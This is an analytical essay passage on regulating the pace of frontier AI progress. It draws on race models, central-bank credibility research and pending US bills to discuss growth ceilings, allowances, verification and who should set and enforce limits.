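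| Rule | Leader after one year | Follower after one year | Growth at the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling of 180 | 180 | Up to 180 | 10 |
| Equal allowances of 10 | 180 | 165 | 10 |
| Tradable allowances, if the follower sells all its points | 190 | 155 | 20 |
| Common ceiling of 180, with at most 15 points for any company | 180 | 170 | 10 |

Trading emission allowances works for carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same harm whoever emits it. The danger from AI depends mainly on the most capable system, so if the leader buys a follower's equal allowance for capability growth, the growth that matters doubles. Trading allowances for research compute is less damaging. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, a company that buys an equal rival's whole allowance works 1.41 times as fast and gains about 14 points instead of 10. Either kind of trade makes sense only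 under a common ceiling.

A common ceiling helps competition most, and it fits the purpose of the limit, since defenders have already had to deal with models at 170. But those capabilities are new to the follower, whose safety staff would have to cope with 25 points of growth in one year. There would also be two companies at the frontier, either of which could have an accident.

Equal allowances avoid that jump but preserve whatever ranking exists when the law takes effect. Companies would rush to raise their scores beforehand, and a new company would have no score to start from. The follower would also have little reason to obey a rule that kept it 15 points behind indefinitely. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who lagged behind their opponent were more inclined to choose unsafe development. A laboratory game is weak evidence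 about companies, but this one suggests that laggards need some hope of catching up.

The leader has the opposite complaint, because a common ceiling makes it wait while its rival catches up. Waiting may sometimes be in the leader's own interest. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would both stop earning profits if a disaster occurred, which becomes more likely as the frontier moves further ahead of safety. If the danger is high enough, there is an equilibrium in which the follower races while the leader advances to a chosen distance above the safe level, then pauses until either safety or the follower catches up.

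The last row of the table is a reasonable compromise. The follower would reach 170, 185 and 200 in successive years while the leader reached 180, 190 and 200, so the follower would catch up after three years without either making a very large jump.

### The race to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) gives the best-known model of such rivalry. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI. That team succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team doesn't mind who succeeds, to 1, where it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

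Suppose every team knows all the teams' capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. The second team can still win by taking fewer precautions, so the leader cuts its safety until overtaking is no longer worth the risk to the second team. This happens at s = Δ/e (or at full safety, if Δ is larger than e), so a narrow lead is dangerous. The next table applies the paper's formulas with μ = 1.

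| Teams and enmity | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | If each team knows only its own | If all capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The model can also show what happens when a rule binds only some developers. Suppose three teams have capabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.45, with public information and e = 1. Without any rule, the leader is 0.3 ahead, so it chooses s = 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If a law forces the leader alone to take full precautions, its score falls to −0.2 and the race is between the other two teams, which are only 0.05 apart. The winner chooses s = 0.05, and the chance of disaster rises to 95%.

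If the third team didn't exist, the same law would help. The second team could beat the leader with a safety level just under 0.7, so the chance of disaster would be about 30%. If enmity were below 0.3, the second team would rather let the careful leader win. A partial limit is most dangerous when it doesn't cover several closely matched rivals. A ceiling that binds everyone also brings rivals close together, but it removes most of the reward for getting ahead.

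Publishing scores, as a growth limit requires, looks harmful in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their internal capabilities. The results differ because teams in the first model choose once and can't respond to one another, whereas firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can slow down for as long as their rivals do. An enforceable limit is closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

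### One company's restraint and everyone's

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three equal companies that each put half their compute into capability research. As in Gan's model of safety research, the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project. If a rule sets the same research share for all three, at the level best for them jointly, the takeoff lengthens to 69 months and the risk falls to 6%. If only one company adopts that share, its rivals reduce theirs from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%.

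The gap arises because a company racing alone demands a much larger safety benefit before it will accept another month of delay. Under the common rule, the month is worth accepting if it lowers cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for what is lost by waiting. A racing company demands 8.3 points, made up of the same 0.25, another 0.5 because it ignores the risk it imposes on the other two companies, and 7.5 because it fears losing the commercial prize. Gan chose the 7.5 to make the companies race as fast as assumed, so it is not an estimate of how much real companies fear losing.

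The companies' main joint promise so far, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does not limit speed. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, and OpenAI's president. It provides for internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to review the results. The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). In Gan's model, even raising every company's safety research from 5% to 25% of compute lowers the risk only from 75% to 54%, because companies respond to the lower danger by racing faster.

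### Would an agreement to slow down be legal?

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, which might include agreeing to improve their products more slowly. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. AI companies would have a better motive, but a court might still conclude that they were protecting one another's profits. Amodei wants government help with this kind of legal obstacle.

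Some forms of cooperation carry less antitrust risk than others. Gan points to Justice Department guidance under which courts apply a "rule of reason" to certain joint research and standard-setting, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Shared test methods fit this category more easily than a shared growth rate. Talks about prices or output would be hardest to defend. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes legislation and regulatory guidance that could allow safety agreements.

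A statutory limit avoids most of this problem, because companies that obey a law haven't conspired. It would still reduce a kind of competition that the government has welcomed. Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026) reports that in March 2026 Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, called it "a blessing" that at least five frontier laboratories kept overtaking one another on benchmarks. Equal allowances would legally prevent this overtaking. A common ceiling would let new companies catch up and preserve competition over price, reliability and safety.

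### Copying, open weights and China

Followers don't have to discover everything themselves. They can steal a model or its algorithms, or use distillation, which means training their own model on a stronger model's answers. If a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download it and train it further, and no authority can recall it. A ceiling must therefore cover companies that improve someone else's open-weight model. Otherwise a company could take a model at 175, add 8 points and exceed a ceiling of 180 without training a frontier model from scratch.

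Openness can also encourage restraint. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in Gan's model companies would voluntarily slow to the jointly best pace. Actual openness falls well short of this because companies publish late and keep some research private. Published findings would also reach foreign developers that the limit doesn't bind.

This is why copying matters so much to the dispute over China. Opponents of a domestic limit fear that the United States would lose its lead, and Carlsmith, who favours being able to slow down, also worries about unwisely ceding ground to authoritarian states. The AI Futures Project replies that a domestic limit would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and steal.

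Both sides can be right, depending on how much of China's progress comes from copying. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that advances through its own research and by closing a fixed fraction of the remaining gap each month. As an invented example, suppose both countries now gain 15 points a year and China is six months, or 7.5 points, behind. The US then limits itself to 10 points a year, while China sets no limit.

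| Source of China's 15 points a year | What happens to the American lead |
|---|---|
| 12 from copying, 3 from its own research | It shrinks from 7.5 points to about 4.4 and stays there |
| 7.5 from each | It shrinks to about 2.5 points and stays there |
| 3 from copying, 12 from its own research | It disappears after about 2.3 years |

In the first two cases, China also eventually slows to 10 points a year. The US keeps its lead as long as China's own research adds less than the American limit allows, but the lead is smaller. In the first case, the time China would need to catch up if the US stopped altogether falls from 12 months to 9, which leaves less time for a later emergency pause.

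In Gan's calibration, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from copying, which is close to the first case. But that share follows from the AI Futures Project's own estimates of the lead and the catch-up time, so it isn't independent evidence. The share could also fall quickly if Chinese AI began to speed up Chinese research.

Better security and restrictions on chip exports to China would both help the US keep its lead under a limit. If better security halved the rate of copying, the lead would widen to almost 9 points despite the limit. Restricting chip exports would slow China's own research. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains commercially from such restrictions, but the argument fits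 the model.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that racing leaves less time for safety research with the AI systems available at each level of capability. A country that keeps its lead by racing may therefore have little time to use that lead to make the next system safe.

### Can cooperation make things worse?

Rogoff (1985), in *Can International Monetary Cooperation Be Counterproductive*, showed how agreement between governments could backfire. A central bank that creates surprise inflation alone weakens its currency, which makes imports more expensive and pushes inflation up further. Fear of this discourages the bank from creating surprise inflation. When central banks expand the money supply together, their exchange rates stay steady, so the restraint disappears, and workers who foresee this demand higher wages.

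In the earlier model of a tempted authority, the benefit of a surprise was 8 per point, the authority chose an excess of 8, and the loss was 32. Suppose that fear of a weaker currency reduces the perceived benefit to 5. Each bank then chooses an excess of 5, and the loss falls to 12.5. If the banks cooperate, the fear disappears and the loss returns to 32.

Carraro and Giavazzi replied in 1988 that people had misread Rogoff's result as a general case against cooperation. In their model, which also has a conflict between policymakers and private citizens within each country, central banks always do better by cooperating.

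In AI, rivalry mainly has the opposite effect to the one in Rogoff's example. Fear of a rival makes governments allow faster growth, so an agreement should usually slow growth. But a version of his problem could still arise if two governments each kept a strict limit partly because whoever relaxed first would be blamed for restarting the race. If they set the limit jointly, they could raise it from 10 points to 15 together without either falling behind, and the rest of the world would share the danger. An agreement should therefore set a maximum, let any member be stricter, and make the maximum much harder to raise than to lower.

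An agreement among only some countries can go wrong in other ways. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that the least cautious developer may determine the outcome, even if most are careful. The choice of controls also affects the risk. In Gan's simulations with a racing follower, keeping recent models out of research lowers the risk from the leader's own AI but raises the risk for the world. That rule slows the leader mostly in the later stages, so the follower can catch up at a high level of capability. Limits on research compute don't have this effect.

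Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should protect their advantage in computing power. Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* objects that if the risks are as large as Amodei describes, governance can't be limited to one coalition, and calls for a United Nations process on verification. An agreement among democracies could come first, but it would need terms that China might one day accept. Equal growth allowances would be a poor start because they would require China to stay behind permanently.

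### What rival states could check

Talks between the US and China had produced little by late 2026. Around a Chinese state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which can keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack but doesn't limit AI progress. The White House also encouraged further cooperation. Amodei welcomed both steps but urged the US to keep its export controls.

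Under a binding agreement, each side could declare its data centres, let inspectors count chips and confine large training runs to audited sites. Inspectors would also have to search for undeclared chips. The AI Futures Project suggests monitoring the connections between chips and modifying hardware so that it can only run finished models. It warns that without such preparation, two countries that wanted to stop quickly might have to switch off most of their chips.

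Algorithms are much harder to monitor, and Carlsmith points out that algorithmic progress makes any hidden chips more powerful. Suppose a country hides 1% of its research compute, and algorithmic efficiency rises sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated. After two years, the hidden chips can do the same work that 36% of the country's research compute could do at the start. After three years, they can do more than twice the work that all of it could.

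Comparing capability scores would also be difficult. Each country can test the other's public models without permission, but testing secret models would require giving foreign evaluators access. Carlsmith expects that an international body would find it hard to approve further progress unless its members shared algorithms and other secrets. An annual growth limit would have this problem from the start because it allows some progress every year. An agreed limit on research compute would be easier to verify, and tests of public models could provide a rough check on whether the limit was working.

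Inspectors must also find cheating early enough for the other side to respond. Gan examines a mutual pause in which both countries keep adding chips. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed research would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen frontier. After two years of compliance, it would need less than 6. In Gan's example, which uses invented national payoffs, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months. At the start, a 32% chance of timely detection is enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

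## Deciding who sets the limit and what makes them keep it

Someone has to choose the purpose of a growth limit, set the yearly figure, measure growth, adjust the controls and punish breaches. An agency that did all of this would be judging its own success. Britain divides the equivalent work on inflation among three bodies. The government chooses the target, the Bank of England has set interest rates to meet it since 1997, and a separate statistics office calculates inflation. The economists Guy Debelle and Stanley Fischer argued for this kind of split in 1994, recommending that central banks choose how to pursue their goals but not the goals themselves.

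### Dividing the work

| Job | Who might do it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | The legislature | No test can settle how much danger is worth accepting for earlier cures |
| Setting the yearly figure | An independent authority, between a legal minimum and maximum | The figure depends on new evidence, some of it secret |
| Measuring growth | A separate evaluation office | The authority would prefer a low result |
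| Adjusting the controls | The authority, starting from a published formula | Companies need to predict most changes |
| Punishing breaches | Automatic rules for small breaches, a court for large ones | Officials hesitate to punish, but measurements are noisy |

A separate office should measure the growth of AI capability, as Argentina's experience with inflation statistics shows. In 2007 the Argentine government replaced officials responsible for the consumer price index, and for years afterwards official inflation was about half of what private economists estimated. An AI authority that measured growth itself could hide a breach by underreporting growth, without changing the limit.

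American proposals don't yet separate measurement from control. A bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, to monitor how far AI systems develop their own successors. Another bill, the SAFE AI Act, would let CAISI limit capability growth. If both passed, CAISI would help measure the problem and also be responsible for controlling it.

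### A head who is stricter than the public

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985), Kenneth Rogoff proposed remedying time inconsistency by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. People then expect less inflation, so they ask for smaller pay rises. But such a banker does too little to protect jobs after a shock, so Rogoff concluded that the banker should be stricter than the public, but only up to a point.

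The earlier data-centre example shows how this could work for AI. Once companies had built extra research capacity, relaxing the limit was worth $130 billion but added a risk that the public valued at $70 billion, leaving a net gain of $60 billion. Keeping the limit was worth $40 billion, so an authority that shared the public's values relaxed it. Now suppose that a genuine emergency could arise, in which faster growth would be worth $110 billion and carry the same risk.

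| How heavily the head counts the risk | Response to the extra data centres | Response to the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| As the public does | Relaxes the limit, so companies build them | Allows faster growth |
| 1.4 times as heavily | Keeps the limit, so companies don't build them | Allows faster growth |
| Twice as heavily | Keeps the limit, so companies don't build them | Refuses, which costs the public $40 billion |

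With these figures, any weight between about 1.3 and 1.6 gives the right answer both times. Nobody can measure a candidate's caution that precisely, and people who want the job may exaggerate it. An appointment rule could still help. The legislature could choose the head from serving board members whose individual votes are on record, and exclude anyone who had recently worked for an AI company or owned shares in one. But a president who wanted faster growth would look for the least cautious person who met these conditions.

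### A charge for every point

Carl Walsh suggested changing the banker's incentives instead of looking for an unusual banker. In *Optimal Contracts for Central Bankers* (1995), he showed that a fixed charge for each point of inflation could remove the temptation to inflate and leave the banker free to respond to shocks.

In the Barro–Gordon example, each point of unexpected growth brought the authority a benefit of 8, so it allowed 8 points too many. A charge of 8 per point cancels that benefit, and the authority allows no excess. If an emergency raises the benefit to 11, the authority allows 3 points. Without the charge it would also add 3, going from 8 to 11, so the charge removes the ordinary excess without weakening the response to an emergency. A strict head who counted the danger double would allow 4 points in an ordinary year and 5.5 in the emergency, which removes only half the excess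 and also halves the emergency response.

New Zealand came closest to holding a central banker to an inflation target by contract. Its law let the government dismiss the central bank's governor for missing the agreed target. Inflation rose above the target range in the mid-1990s, but the governor, Don Brash, kept his job. Bennett McCallum had pointed out in 1995 that such a contract only moves the problem to the government, which has to enforce the contract and may not want to.

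For an AI authority, the contract could require the head to keep measured growth within the limit and deduct a fixed amount from the head's pay for each point above it. Even if true growth were exactly at the limit, measurement noise of the size estimated earlier would cost the head an average of 1.2 points' worth of pay a year, unless results below the limit earned a matching bonus. That bonus would reward the head for stopping progress altogether, so the contract would also have to guarantee companies a minimum allowance. Even then, pay may be too weak an incentive when the companies being regulated have billions at stake.

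### Does independence lower inflation?

The best-known evidence comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (1993), in which Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 industrial countries between 1955 and 1988. They scored each central bank's independence by combining two existing indexes, which covered things such as who appointed the bank's leaders and whether the bank had to lend to the government.

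| Country | Independence score | Average inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4 | 3.0% |
| Switzerland | 4 | 3.2% |
| United States | 3.5 | 4.1% |
| Spain | 1.5 | 8.5% |
| New Zealand | 1 | 7.6% |

Countries with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation, and Alesina and Summers found no sign that this came with slower growth or higher unemployment. But a correlation across 16 countries can't show that independence caused the low inflation. Governments can also easily ignore a bank's legal independence. Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found in 1992 that legal independence didn't predict inflation in developing countries. How often governments replaced the bank's governor predicted it better.

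Adam Posen offered a different explanation in work published in 1993 and 1995. Inflation reduces the value of loans, so banks and other lenders oppose it. He argued that where they have political influence, they defend both low inflation and the central bank that delivers it, and that the central bank's independence depends on this support. Posen measured lenders' influence through features such as the range of business banks could do and whether the country had a federal system. His measure predicted both independence and low inflation, and once he accounted for it, independence explained little more of the variation in inflation.

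### Who would defend an AI authority?

An AI authority would start with public sympathy. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) mentions a poll in which voters wanted the next US president to back an AI slowdown. *AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that candidates who promised tougher rules on data centres won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia in November. But people often oppose a local data centre because of electricity bills, and they may not support a cap on a capability index.

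By Posen's argument, a limit also needs organised supporters who notice every small breach. Lenders play this role for inflation because they lose a little from each extra point. The harm from an extra point of AI growth might be invisible until a disaster, while chipmakers, investors and the leading developers would feel the cost of restraint every quarter. The most dependable allies might be insurers that cover cyberattacks, large companies that have to repair their software, and AI developers that trail the leader. A shared limit would give trailing developers time to catch up and a strong reason to report a leader that cheated, but they would lose interest once they drew level.

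Regulators can also come to depend financially on the companies they supervise. Before the bank Washington Mutual failed in 2008, its fees supplied 12% to 15% of the revenue of its main regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. If five AI companies of equal size funded an authority the same way, each would supply 20% of its revenue. It would be safer for the companies to pay a tax set by law, and for the legislature to fund the authority several years in advance.

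Expertise is harder to separate from the industry. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised a proposed federal framework, noting that nobody had agreed on how to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control, and that CAISI would develop the methods later with the companies it was measuring. A company can benefit from this without corrupting anyone if it knows more than the officials do about which tests its next model will pass easily. Publishing the methods and letting outside researchers challenge them would reduce this advantage. So would letting the authority pay salaries closer to the industry's.

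### Making a promise expensive to break

| Device | What it makes harder | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit written into statute | Loosening the limit quietly | The legislature can amend it, and corrects mistakes slowly |
| Fixed, overlapping terms | Replacing the whole board after an election | Little use if the president can dismiss members |
| Published forecasts | Inventing an excuse after a miss | Forecasts may reveal companies' secret models |
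| Explanatory letters | Ignoring a miss | A letter costs little to write |
| Automatic penalties | Hesitating to punish | The legislature may cancel a severe penalty before it takes effect |
| Deposits | Hesitating to punish | Large deposits are expensive even for honest companies |

Even companies benefit from a statute, because they can't plan around rules that officials make up during an emergency. Earlier in 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Fable model over a security vulnerability. LawAI criticises the government for improvising with powers meant for other purposes and giving the company no due process, whether or not the decision was right.

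The Federal Reserve has seven governors with 14-year terms, one of which ends every two years, so a president normally fills only two seats in a four-year term. That schedule is too slow for a limit meant to last a year or two. On a five-member board with five-year terms and one vacancy a year, a new president would have to fill three vacancies to choose a majority. But fixed terms don't protect members who can be dismissed at will. In August 2025 President Trump announced that he was dismissing Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, and she sued to keep her seat.

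The Bank of England's governor has to write a public letter to the finance minister whenever inflation is more than one percentage point above or below the 2% target. The letter explains what went wrong, what the bank will do and how soon inflation should return to target. This requirement didn't keep inflation from reaching 11.1% in October 2022, and the letters are more useful for comparing one explanation with the next. An AI authority that blamed an unusually large training run three years in a row would look careless or dishonest. If it also published forecasts beforehand, its explanations would be easier to check, because honest errors should fall on both sides of the forecast.

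Automatic penalties work only if people are willing to let them take effect. A 1985 American law required across-the-board spending cuts whenever the expected budget deficit exceeded a yearly ceiling. Congress raised the ceilings in 1987, and in 1990, facing very large cuts, it replaced the system. Under a growth limit, only modest penalties should therefore be automatic, such as a smaller allowance the next year.

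With a deposit, the authority already holds the money when a breach occurs, so it doesn't have to collect a huge fine from a company the country depends on. In the earlier example, a company that expected to gain $2 billion from hidden growth and saw a 25% chance of detection would comply only if it stood to lose more than $8 billion. If tying up money costs 5% a year, a deposit of that size would cost an honest company $400 million annually. Better auditing that raised the chance of detection to 80% would cut the deposit to $2.5 billion and the yearly cost to $125 million. The company should lose its deposit for deleting logs or hiding a model, but not just for scoring a point over the limit.

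### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three serious bills on frontier AI. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up testing and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Power over the pace of progress | Who tests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | CAISI may require limits on the growth of capability or of inputs | Government evaluators inside companies | The measure, the number and the standard of proof |
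| MONITOR Act | None directly, but each advanced model needs approval before release | Independent verification organisations | Whether approval should depend on how fast capability is growing |
| FRONTIER Act | None directly, and no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | How much growth or risk is too much |
| Amodei's principles | A 60–90 day wait, and power to block models whose safeguards lag behind | Agencies or licensed third parties, plus embedded evaluators | The thresholds and the agency |

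The SAFE AI Act is the only bill with support from both parties, and the only one that would allow a growth limit. It includes civil penalties and emergency powers, and its sponsors are still asking experts for advice, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The bill would let CAISI order companies to specify and "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". CAISI could also require a minimum of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

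This power lets CAISI set a limit but doesn't yet commit it to keeping one. CAISI could set no limit at all, or raise one whenever the pressure grew. Athey and colleagues' result supports putting a maximum in the law itself instead. The wording also seems to allow a different limit for each company, which could preserve their current ranking.

Most of the bill would take effect after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. At 14 index points a year, the frontier would rise by 21 points during the delay. At the 29 points a year that dprkay estimated for Anthropic's internal models, it would rise by more than 40. Companies could also use the delay to stockpile data, chips and unfinished models.

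Senator Adam Schiff, the sponsor of the MONITOR Act, had argued in September for truly independent monitors in every AI company. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) calls this one of the most promising suggestions. The bill itself would create a licensing system. A regulator could use licences to limit growth by refusing any model above a yearly ceiling, but a court might question whether the law authorised that.

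The FRONTIER Act mainly aims to make companies' work visible. According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the July version gives rule-making power to a new under secretary whom the Commerce Secretary appoints. That official would have no obvious protection from a government that wanted faster growth. *Congress moves at tech pace* says the July bill covered any developer that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Larger developers, with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years, also had to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit. The bill sets no growth limit, but these audits could supply data for a later one.

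Amodei's five principles are risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period and pacing. In September he considered pacing AI either by limiting the compute used for capability research or by blocking models that reached certain capabilities without safety and security to match. He now prefers blocking because, as Parekh explains, it rewards companies for making models safer. His pacing principle is therefore a safety gate, and a company with good safeguards could advance as fast as it liked, apart from the waiting period.

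Parekh thinks the principles together come close to a licence to train AI, with an agency able to stop a training run even without an imminent risk. Amodei is clear that government should enforce them, whereas OpenAI published a call for limits the same day without naming an enforcer. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he opposes protecting companies from lawsuits merely because they complied with regulation. Mowshowitz quotes and endorses these passages.

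### Should the industry write the rules?

Karpf doesn't think Amodei is lying, but objects that Anthropic consistently supports rules that require competitors to do what Anthropic already does, and that it could revise its proposals whenever they got in its way. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent for embedded evaluators, but bank supervisors are effective because the government requires them and can impose ruinous fines. Without government enforcement, Karpf expects the evaluators to be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

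This argument is clearest for salaries. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn as much and the company's backers pay them, they depend on the people they are judging. If they earn a fifth as much for similar work alongside the company's staff, many will eventually apply to join the company.

Events in October supported Karpf. Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Companies could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first'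 approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Six weeks after the leak, Amodei proposed much stronger powers, including the power to block internal training. This answers part of Karpf's objection, since a licensing agency is not self-regulation. It also shows that public criticism can greatly change a company's position, in either direction. Congress needs the companies' technical knowledge, but it can get it through testimony and compulsory disclosure without letting the companies draft the thresholds.

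### Different kinds of pacing, different allies

Politicians may act before these questions have answers. Leicht expects them to try pacing soon, because either the speed of progress or a series of incidents will frighten them. Leicht also thinks the American lead is large enough that fear of China may no longer stop them.

Limits on inputs are the most popular kind now because they are easy to measure and agree on. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move computing power from research to serving users, and the investor David Sacks has similarly argued for using it for products. Companies can support this for commercial reasons, but Leicht warns that such limits seem fairly easy to game. Parekh expects a compute cap to reduce demand for chips, which would turn chipmakers against it. A cap on only the share of compute used for research might avoid this, because companies could still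 buy as many chips as their customers would pay for.

Safety gates attract people who want strict standards and repel those who see such standards as a burden. A growth limit could win votes from some of those opponents because, as Leicht points out, someone could reject every substantive safety rule and still want slower progress. Someone else could favour strict safety rules and see no need to slow down.

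Such a coalition might not last, because its members would agree on going slower but not on how to use the extra time. They could split as soon as a safe-looking model reached the ceiling. Leicht thinks lasting pacing would combine input limits, safety gates and speed limits in sequence. This makes sense politically as well as technically, because a cap on research compute could pass first and provide some of the measurement that a growth limit needs. The public argument will stay confused until proponents say which mechanism they want, since opponents can accuse them of wanting any of the three.

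### Signs of credibility before a crisis

It is possible to test whether people believe in a limit without waiting for a crisis. Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson (2010), in *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?*, studied bonds in the United States, Britain and Sweden. Some government bonds compensate investors for inflation and others don't, so the gap between their yields reflects the inflation investors expect, plus a payment for risk. The researchers calculated this gap for inflation many years ahead and checked whether it moved on days when economic news surprised the market.

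If investors trust the central bank, today's news shouldn't change their view of inflation ten years from now. News did change that view in the United States, which had no formal target at the time, and in Britain before the Bank of England became independent in 1997. After independence, news no longer had this effect in Britain, and Sweden's inflation target also seemed to keep expectations steady. The change within Britain is only weak evidence against Posen. Lenders' influence probably didn't grow overnight, but investors may also have been responding to the new government, which had come to power just days before it announced the bank's independence.

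An AI authority could run a similar test with forecasters or a prediction market. Suppose the limit is 10 points a year and a new model unexpectedly adds 5. Under a yearly rule, the higher score becomes the new base. If everyone trusts the limit, forecasts of the level in three years should still rise, but forecasts of growth during the third year should stay at 10 points.

These forecasts can also show how likely people think the limit is to survive. If forecasters expect growth of 10 points with the limit and 20 without it, an average forecast of 13 implies a 30% chance that the limit will have collapsed. In the earlier stockpiling example, companies found it profitable to prepare for a suspension when its chance exceeded 10%, so a forecast of 13 would be a warning sign. But prediction markets on such questions are small, and a company could cheaply move the price to make a limit look likely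 to collapse.

Construction is harder to fake as evidence of whether companies expect the limit to hold. On the earlier figures, a company should build extra data centres only if it thinks the chance that the authority will relax the limit is greater than two in three. An authority could monitor what companies build, which power contracts they sign and whether their new chips are better suited to research or to serving customers. It should give less weight to projects that would be profitable whether or not it relaxed the limit.

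Share prices are another possible signal. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day it announced its 14-day wait and postponed a training run, according to Parekh (2026), also in *AI*. Investors apparently didn't expect these steps to cost much, or thought they might prevent something stricter. This is weak evidence because it covers only one morning's trading, and the shares had fallen below their initial price the week before.

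The behavior of companies close to the ceiling would be the most direct evidence of whether they expect the authority to enforce the limit. If several stop at 9 or 9.5 points and postpone their next model until January, they probably do. If they keep training at full speed in November with almost no allowance left, they probably expect an exception. A cluster of scores just under 10 could also mean that companies have learned to manipulate the test, so auditors should retest those models first.
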